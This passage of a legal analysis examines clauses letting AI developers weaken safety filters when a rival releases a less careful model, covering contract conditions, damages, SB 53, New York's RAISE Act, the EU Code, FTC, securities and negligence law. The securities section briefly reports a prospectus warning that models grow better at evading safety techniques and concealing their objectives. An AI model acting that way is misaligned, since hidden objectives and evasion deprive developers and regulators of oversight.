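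The second Restatement drops the traditional terms "condition precedent" and "condition subsequent." Section 224 keeps the word "condition" for the first kind of event, and section 230 covers events that extinguish a duty already due, along with any claim for breach.

An example in *Breach* suggests that an ordinary override falls mostly under section 224. Someone promises ten yearly payments, but none will be payable, "whether or not overdue," if he dies within the ten years. His being alive is a condition of each new payment, and his death also discharges payments he already owes. A developer similarly owes filtering day by day, so the absence of a rival's release is a condition of each new day's filtering. The release wouldn't excuse earlier breaches unless the contract contained words like "whether or not overdue," which a customer should refuse.

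This classification could hurt the customer. If claimants have to prove conditions, the customer would have to prove that no company anywhere had released such a model. Section 227 favors the condition reading when the wording is doubtful, and the drafters applied it to facts very like those in *Gray*. A court would probably still make the developer prove the release, since the developer claims to know of it. But the customer should write the trigger as an exception ("unless a rival releases") and put the burden of proof on the developer, as in the evaluator clause. A duty "on any day when no rival has yet released" is the most useful wording under section 76 but the worst for the burden of proof.

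Conditions are easier to plead than to prove. Under Rule 9(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a claimant in federal court can allege generally that all conditions have occurred, but a defendant who denies it must be specific, so the developer would probably have to identify the rival's model early in the case. Someone suing on Anthropic's Appendix A would have to prove the outside event whichever terminology is used, because that event triggers the duty.

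A developer can also lose its excuse through its conduct after the event. In a Missouri restaurant sale reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, the contract ended automatically if the buyers didn't supply a written loan commitment within thirty days. They missed the deadline, but a month later they signed an extension, accepted a key and had the utilities put in their name. They then refused to close, complaining of missing televisions and tax liens. The court held that they had waived the automatic termination, and they owed the seller $95,547.30. A developer might lose its override in the same way if it knew of a rival's release, renewed the contract anyway and later removed the filter for other reasons. But waiver by conduct requires a "clear, unequivocal, and decisive act," so silence would not be enough.

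### Damages when the developer has a choice

A court normally awards expectation damages, the money that would put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. If a promise allows more than one performance, American courts generally base the comparison on the one that produces the smallest award.

In *Walker v. Hayes* (1956), a Supreme Court of New Hampshire case, the defendant could settle an obligation in either cash or stock but chose neither by the deadline. The claimant argued that the choice had passed to him. The court disagreed and measured his loss by the stock. He recovered nothing because he already had the stock and the delay had cost him nothing.

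The rule can defeat even a shared expectation. In *Branhill Realty Co. v. Montgomery Ward & Co.*, which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1932, a landlord agreed to build on Long Island and lease part of the building to the retailer. Both expected a chain store there, and the retailer's negotiator had said that its stores usually doubled the value of neighboring property. The retailer backed out, and the landlord sued for $750,000 in lost land value. Because the lease allowed any lawful commercial use, including a warehouse that would have added nothing to the land's value, the landlord got only nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes a breach without a proven loss.

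Under a competitor trigger, the developer must keep the full filter until the rival's release, so damages for that period are based on the full filter's value. After the release, the developer may switch to a weaker filter, and damages drop to the value of that one. The developer's repeated statements that it hoped to keep the stronger filter don't change this, just as the shared expectation of a chain store made no difference.

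The customer may be able to delay that drop. Williston, in *Negative Agreements*, gives the example of a fire insurer that may rebuild a damaged house instead of paying. Until the insurer chooses to rebuild, its only duty is to pay. OpenAI's section 4.3 is similar, because OpenAI may lower its original safeguards only after meeting the section's requirements. A customer could argue that damages should be measured by the original safeguards until then, even if the rival has already acted.

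Williston states the general rule a little differently from the courts. He measures damages by the alternative least onerous to the promisor, which isn't always the one worth least to the claimant. For example, a developer's cheapest option might be to withdraw the model, which would protect the biosecurity foundation better than a weak filter. The foundation would then recover more under Williston's wording than under the "smallest recovery" wording in *Walker* and *Branhill*.

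McLauchlan, writing mainly about New Zealand law in *An Unsound Rule for the Assessment of Contract Damages*, argues that courts should abandon the rule because it conflicts with the principle of compensating claimants for what they lost. Without it, a customer could try to prove that the developer would in fact have kept the full filter.

### A worked example

Suppose the customer values the filter at $100,000 a month for 12 months, so an unconditional promise would be worth $1.2 million. Now suppose the promise has a trigger that ends the duty entirely and has a 10% chance of occurring at the end of each month.

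The duty is certain to be in force in the first month. It is in force in the second month with probability 0.9, in the third with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on. It outlasts all twelve month-ends with probability 0.9^12, or about 28%. The average number of months it lasts is the sum of the monthly probabilities:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^11 = (1 − 0.9^12) / 0.1 ≈ 7.2

At $100,000 a month, the promise is worth about $718,000. If the monthly chance is 50%, the same calculation gives about 2 months.

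A duty that remains after the trigger adds value in the months that follow. If the weaker filter is worth $40,000 a month and the duty to run the full filter lasts 7.2 months on average, the duty to run the weaker one covers the other 4.8 months and adds about $193,000.

| Situation | No duty after the trigger | Weaker filter worth $40,000 a month after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% monthly chance of the trigger | about $718,000 | about $911,000 |
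| 50% monthly chance of the trigger | about $200,000 | about $600,000 |
| Trigger known to have occurred at the end of month 4 | $400,000 | $720,000 |
| No trigger all year | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

If there is a 50% chance each month that a rival's release triggers the override, the duty that remains afterward triples the value of the promise. A customer who expects such a release soon should therefore care more about the remaining duty than about the wording of the trigger.

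These figures assume that the trigger can occur only at the end of each month. If it could occur at the start instead, the $718,000 would fall to about $646,000. The figures also assume that the chance of the trigger occurring stays constant, but it probably rises as rivals get closer to the developer's level.

The last two rows of the table matter because a lawsuit often takes longer than a year, and by then the court will know whether the trigger occurred. The English case *Golden Strait Corporation v. Nippon Yusen Kubishka Kaisha* (House of Lords, 2007) involved this situation. A company had chartered a tanker for seven years, and either side could cancel if war broke out between certain countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Iraq. The company returned the ship in December 2001, almost four years early. The arbitrator found that war with Iraq was "merely a possibility"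 at that time, but it began in March 2003, before he had assessed damages.

The judges held by three to two that the owners could recover nothing for the period after the war began, because the company would have canceled then. Lord Scott reasoned that a court should reduce damages in proportion to the chance of a terminating event, but need not estimate that chance once the event has happened. In dissent, Lord Bingham thought that the owners had lost a charter with nearly four years to run, and that commercial parties need to know the value of a claim when the breach occurs.

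An American court could easily agree with the majority. Under the Restatement's comments, reproduced by Open Casebook, expectation damages depend on circumstances when performance was due, not when the parties signed. The $718,000 figure is therefore most useful for setting a price or settling a dispute during the year. Once the year ends, the customer's damages will probably depend on what the rival actually did, provided the developer shows that it would have used the override.

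A court also subtracts whatever the customer saved by not having to perform. If the foundation had promised $1 million for the version worth $718,000 and hadn't yet paid, a breach would leave it better off, so it would have no expectation damages.

None of this affects whether the promise is binding. Courts don't weigh the value of consideration, so the 50% version is as binding as the 10% version. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis*, a Texas court made a woman repay $2,000 for a wartime loan of Greek currency that she said was worth only $25. The foundation can't escape a bad price by showing that a rival was likely to release a model within weeks.

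### Eisenberg's argument that a chance is enough

If a promise worth very little can be consideration, it's fair to ask why an unconditioned override gives the foundation nothing at all. The developer may well keep the filter, and the chance that it will has some value to the foundation. Eisenberg made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Principles of Consideration* (1982), where he argued that courts should abandon the illusory promise rule.

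Eisenberg argues that courts misread deals with an illusory promise as failed exchanges of promises, when one side has really made a promise in return for being given a chance. In his example, a law student with mediocre grades offers to work for a firm for a year at $12,000, a third of its normal starting salary. The firm may dismiss him at any time. It hires him, and he leaves after three months for another job. Under the usual rule he isn't bound, because the firm promised him nothing. Eisenberg notes that the student's promise would clearly be binding if the firm had paid him $500 for it, and the chance to prove himself may be worth much more than that to him. Eisenberg would deal with unfair bargains directly, through the rule against unconscionable contracts. He adds that many of the cases, including *Miami Coca-Cola*, involved merchants who probably understood what they were getting.

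The usual reply is that a court can't value something one party may withhold entirely. Williston wrote that a promise to give whatever the promisor chooses could be satisfied by something "so infinitely near nothing" that it has no calculable value. People can at least estimate the chance that a competitor will trigger the override. But if the developer can override the promise without any condition, the foundation may have no better chance of seeing the filter run than it had before the promise, since the developer might have run it anyway.

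Eisenberg is more persuasive about the student, because the firm did something for the student by hiring him. A developer that merely says it will probably keep an existing filter has done much less. Even if Eisenberg is right, only the side that made the real promise is bound. The foundation would have to pay its grant but couldn't make the developer run the filter. The foundation's damages would also be zero, because the least the developer could do under the contract is nothing.

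### Proving the loss and getting a court order

The $100,000 is the hardest figure to prove in the worked example. In principle, a claimant can recover the value that performance had for it personally, even if nobody else would pay as much. In the Restatement's example, a homeowner orders a monument so ugly that it would lower the price of the house, and the builder abandons the job. The homeowner can recover the $6,000 it costs to have someone else finish the monument. But a claimant can't recover losses that the other side couldn't foresee or that the claimant can't show with reasonable certainty.

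Unlike the homeowner, who can hire another builder, a customer can't hire anyone else to filter the developer's model for all its other users. It could buy a filter for its own staff and claim the cost, but the wider danger would remain. The safeguard's main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people, whose losses the customer can't recover as its own.

The developer might also argue that the customer lost nothing if the year passed without an attack. Another of the Restatement's examples supports this. A landowner pays for a test well next door that both sides expect to raise the value of his land by $1 million, and the driller breaks the contract. Other exploration then shows that the region has no oil, so the landowner's expectation damages are zero. The customer could answer that it paid for protection during the year, as an insurance buyer does, and went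 without that protection whether or not an attack occurred.

If an attack did happen, the customer would have to link it to the missing filter, and the developer could argue that the attacker would have used another model. Williston notes that when someone breaks a promise not to compete, their profits can be evidence of what the claimant lost. That method doesn't work here, because the computing power a developer saves by removing a filter is not evidence of the customer's loss.

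A refund is often more realistic. A customer who paid for the filter can ask for its money back by proving what it paid, without having to prove what the filter would have prevented. It might also recover money it spent relying on the promise, such as the cost of building a product around the filtered model.

Because damages are a poor substitute, the customer has a good argument for a court order. The Restatement's remedies, listed in *Breach*, include orders to perform, injunctions and declarations of rights. But a judge would hesitate to supervise a filter on a model that the developer updates every few weeks, especially if the contract required only "sufficient" safeguards. The order would also have to end if a rival triggered the override, which could bring the parties back to court. An injunction against offering the model without a named filter would be easier to supervise. Judge Bryan's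 objection in *Miami Coca-Cola*, that courts don't make orders one party can nullify, would be weaker because the developer couldn't create the trigger at will. A declaration that the trigger has not occurred would be a more modest remedy still, and the customer wouldn't have to prove a money loss to get it.

The parties can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing on a sum in advance. The developer could promise to pay $100,000 for each month it runs without a filter before the trigger and $40,000 for each such month afterwards. According to Williston, courts enforce an agreed sum unless it is a penalty, so the customer should keep a record of how it reached those numbers. The customer could base them on the extra price it paid for a filtered model or the cost of its own monitoring. A statutory penalty, where one applies, doesn't depend on the customer's loss.

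## Using the clause where no contract is needed

Consideration isn't required for a statutory penalty, a deception claim or a claim for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. So a regulator, an investor or an injured stranger might be able to use an override's trigger against a developer that made no contract about its safeguards.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its unreleased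 models from theft.

According to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's material contribution, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

California sets no minimum level of safeguards and lets developers choose their own safeguards. Under *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

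Suppose a developer's framework promises to keep a filter unless a rival releases a comparable model without one. If the developer removes the filter to save money before any rival has done so, it has failed to comply, even though nobody gave it anything for the promise. If the framework let it remove the filter at any time, it would have complied. So the difference between a conditioned and an unconditioned override matters under the statute too.

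The wording of the trigger also matters. California excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it does not extend this excuse to breaking the framework itself. A developer that invoked the clause because it honestly but wrongly believed a rival had released an unfiltered model would still have broken a framework that says "if a rival releases." It might not have broken one that says "if we determine that a rival has released," because it did make that determination.

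No provision in section 22757.12 lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has lowered its own. The closest provision in the act is an exclusion for information that is already public. The California State Assembly's analysis describes it as covering output in substantially the same form as a publicly available source. The enacted definition is limited to sources other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so a matching answer from a rival's chatbot doesn't qualify a developer for the exclusion.

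A developer can still avoid the trigger by amending its framework. It must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is weaker than the reasonable notice required in *Asmus*, because the public may learn of the change weeks after it happens. But unlike Pacific Bell, a California developer must publish truthful reasons, since a false justification would be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also describe any criteria that trigger updates. If it already plans to lower its safeguards when a careless rival appears and doesn't disclose this, a regulator could ask why.

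Enforcement is the act's main weakness. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, and legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. A long departure could cost more if a court counted it as many violations.

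Employees may matter more than the size of the penalty because they are often the only people who know whether a developer's stated reason is true. PolicyRisk describes anonymous reporting channels, quarterly briefings for directors, and retaliation suits in which a court can shift the burden of proof to the employer and award attorney fees.

The act may not last in its present form either. According to Tech Trenches, a commentary blog, Anthropic promoted a draft federal bill in October 2026 that would have displaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said the bill would override parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and an Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise that language. Amodei has since said that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

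### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could have argued that a risk is no longer unreasonable once a rival's model poses it too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and the 2026 amendments replaced the ban with a requirement that developers publish and follow a framework. In New York, as in California, the wording of a developer's own framework will therefore decide most questions about an override.

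The European Union's AI Act is more demanding because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever their own policies say. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and that test does not seem to depend on how careful their competitors are. A signatory that added a competitor clause to its EU framework would have to persuade the Commission that the extra risk was still acceptable.

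The Code does allow one kind of comparison between models. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it won't consider it necessary to update its safety report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model under an appendix to the Code. The reference model must have acceptable risks, so a rival's carelessly released model shouldn't qualify. The comparison reduces paperwork and testing without lowering the standard of safety.

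| Law | Dates | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Allowance for careless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None, unless the developer's framework contains one |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | New York Attorney General | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | None, unless the developer's framework contains one |
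| EU AI Act, with the Code as a way to comply | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None apparent in the test for accepting risk |

### Which documents these laws reach

A competitor clause gets statutory force in California only if it is in the document the developer uses as its frontier AI framework. Neither section 4.3 nor Appendix A seems to be in such a document.

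OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a separate safety framework under the EU Code. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI says it won't deploy the model without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk." The document contains no competitor clause that would make an exception for what rivals do.

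A lawyer could argue that section 4.3 applies anyway, because OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for governance details. That language is probably too general to bring a specific exception into the newer framework. OpenAI describes the older framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires and use different definitions of catastrophic risk.

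Severe harm in section 4.3 means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so an adjustment could pass OpenAI's test and still raise the risk of an incident that kills 100 people, which California counts as catastrophic.

If section 4.3 is outside the statutory framework, OpenAI can't use it to excuse a violation of that framework. But the Attorney General also can't treat a breach of section 4.3's limits, such as failing to stay more protective than the rival, as a violation of the framework.

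Rivals can still affect OpenAI's statutory duties through OpenAI's own definitions of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a biology model in the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a rival's later model can't raise the baseline. The cybersecurity tiers have no such date. A model is in the second tier if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and OpenAI could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a rival's downloadable model has removed it. If that argument holds, a rival's careless release could loosen OpenAI's duties without any override clause, announcement or minimum level of protection.

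Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks." Its Transparency Hub, a public page about its safety practices, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy (Anthropic 2026, summary last updated July 23). Anyone who wants to use SB 53 against Anthropic should first check whether the compliance framework mentions competitors. If it doesn't, breaking Appendix A would not by itself be a failure to comply with a frontier AI framework. But Anthropic writes that its policy "may serve some regulatory requirements," so a cross-reference between the two documents could change that conclusion.

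SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary documents. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's management of catastrophic risk, and this rule isn't limited to the statutory framework. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under section 4.3 without announcing it, the Attorney General could argue that the published promise to acknowledge adjustments had become misleading. OpenAI could reply that it meant the promise when it wrote it, but that reply would be much weaker if the company repeated the promise after the adjustment or deliberately left it on its website while doing the opposite.

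### Deception and the trigger

General consumer law applies to similar conduct, even without a statute about AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that a contract existed or that the company intended to deceive.

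The agency has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are also published documents that customers rarely pay for separately. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it out and later rewrote its policy to allow this. In a 2004 case, the agency charged that breaking the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled, so no court ruled on the theory, but the case is a useful precedent against a developer that avoids its trigger by rewriting its framework.

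A trigger helps a regulator because it makes the claim specific. If a developer says only that it takes safety seriously, a regulator would struggle to prove that a weaker filter made the statement false. If the developer says it will weaken the filter only after a rival's release, the regulator can check when the filter changed and which release came before it. The trigger also protects an honest developer, because customers who knew about the exception can't easily complain when the developer uses it properly. An override with no conditions protects the developer even more, since a reader has no reason to expect the safeguard to last.

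The claim still has to matter to customers. Some businesses choose an AI supplier partly for its safety record, and the Federal Trade Commission would have an easier case if the developer had used its framework in sales. Customers who sue on their own under California's unfair competition law have to show that they lost money or property, perhaps by paying more because of the claim, and most users of a free chatbot couldn't show that.

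### What Anthropic told investors

SB 53 doesn't count a fall in share value as damage, so investors have to rely on securities law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the company's registration statement, the filing that contains its prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's filing became public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19, in what Tech Trenches describes as an $81 billion offering.

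The prospectus warns investors about AI in unusually strong terms. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that about 94 of roughly 300 pages concern risks. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

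Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads the filing as committing Anthropic to accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. That matches the reasoning behind the February 2026 rewrite, so an investor would struggle to claim that Anthropic hid its intention to keep going while its rivals did. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

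The filing's statement about a delay is easier to check. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts, but believes some delay did occur because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors with a strong enough case could also get the internal schedule through court-ordered disclosure, which readers of a safety policy normally can't do.

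A competitor trigger in a prospectus could mislead investors in at least two ways. A company might say that it would relax a safeguard only after a rival's release, even though its executives had already decided to relax it regardless. It might also warn that it "may" relax safeguards if competitors do, after it had already done so. In 2021, the federal appeals court for California let investors pursue a claim of this second kind against Google's parent, because the company had referred them to old warnings about privacy without revealing a flaw it had already discovered.

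Section 11 only covers what was untrue or misleading when the registration statement took effect, so a later departure from the policy wouldn't be enough. For statements after the listing, including Amodei's November 30 essay, investors would usually have to prove that the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

They would also have to show that the policy contained more than ideals. In 2017 the same appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code it promoted, because such codes are inherently aspirational. The "public goals" in Anthropic's Roadmap are probably aspirational too. A commitment that depends on a named event is easier to treat as a statement of fact about how the company makes decisions, although one based on a "significant lead" leaves much room for opinion.

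### Negligence and the careless rival

Someone injured by an AI system could sue for negligence even if they had never read a safety framework, bought a product or owned a share. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models. Nolan quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

A claimant would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury. The framework mostly helps prove the failure to take reasonable care, because it shows that the developer knew about the danger and considered a particular safeguard worthwhile. If the developer then dropped the safeguard when the trigger hadn't occurred, it would have trouble explaining why the safeguard was no longer needed.

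States differ on how much weight they give a company's own rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed an employer's safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care. A New York developer could therefore argue that its framework required more than reasonable care and that it still met that standard after dropping part of the framework.

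The developer could also use the framework in its own defense. If it waited for a real release, tested the rival's model, kept a stronger filter than the rival and published its reasons, it would have good evidence that it decided carefully. But following the clause wouldn't be conclusive, because the developer wrote it and a court decides what care the law requires.

The developer also could not rely on its rivals' practices as a complete defense. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio forecasts of the bad weather, but these two had no working receivers. Most tug companies didn't supply them. The Second Circuit still held the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common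 practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but is never the measure of it, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand also noted that tugs had no settled custom about radios, because some carried them and others did not. His remark about a whole industry was therefore broader than the case needed, though courts have followed it widely. A developer that relied on a single careless rival would have an even weaker argument than the tug owners, who could point to most of their competitors.

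The case also supports a claimant when a rival of the defendant is more careful. The tug owners were in much the same position as Anthropic in its general upleveling scenario, because some competitors were using a cheap, effective device. A claimant could argue that Anthropic accepts the comparison in its own policy. The argument is harder to make for expensive safeguards such as OpenAI's newer monitoring, which uses a lot of compute, than for a tug's radio.

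A rival's release can still matter in a negligence case, because it may change how much harm a safeguard prevents. Under Judge Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of 4% × $1 billion = $40 million a year, so removing it would be negligent. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, and three-quarters of the attacks that the filter used to prevent now happen anyway. The filter now prevents an expected loss of only 1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year, which is less than it costs.

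These numbers are invented, and a real developer would find them very hard to estimate, but the example shows what it would have to prove. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the developer needs evidence that attackers would switch to the rival, because the rival's lack of a filter isn't enough. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is roughly the right test, and the records behind that assessment could become the best evidence for either the developer or the claimant.

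The developer could make a similar argument about causation: the attacker would have used the rival's model and done the same damage. The claimant normally has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, so this argument could defeat a claim even if the developer had no good reason to drop its filter. The argument would be weaker if the rival's model was slower, harder to run or less capable at the task.

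Neither argument helps when a misaligned model causes harm on its own initiative, because the rival's model would not have injured the same people in the same way.
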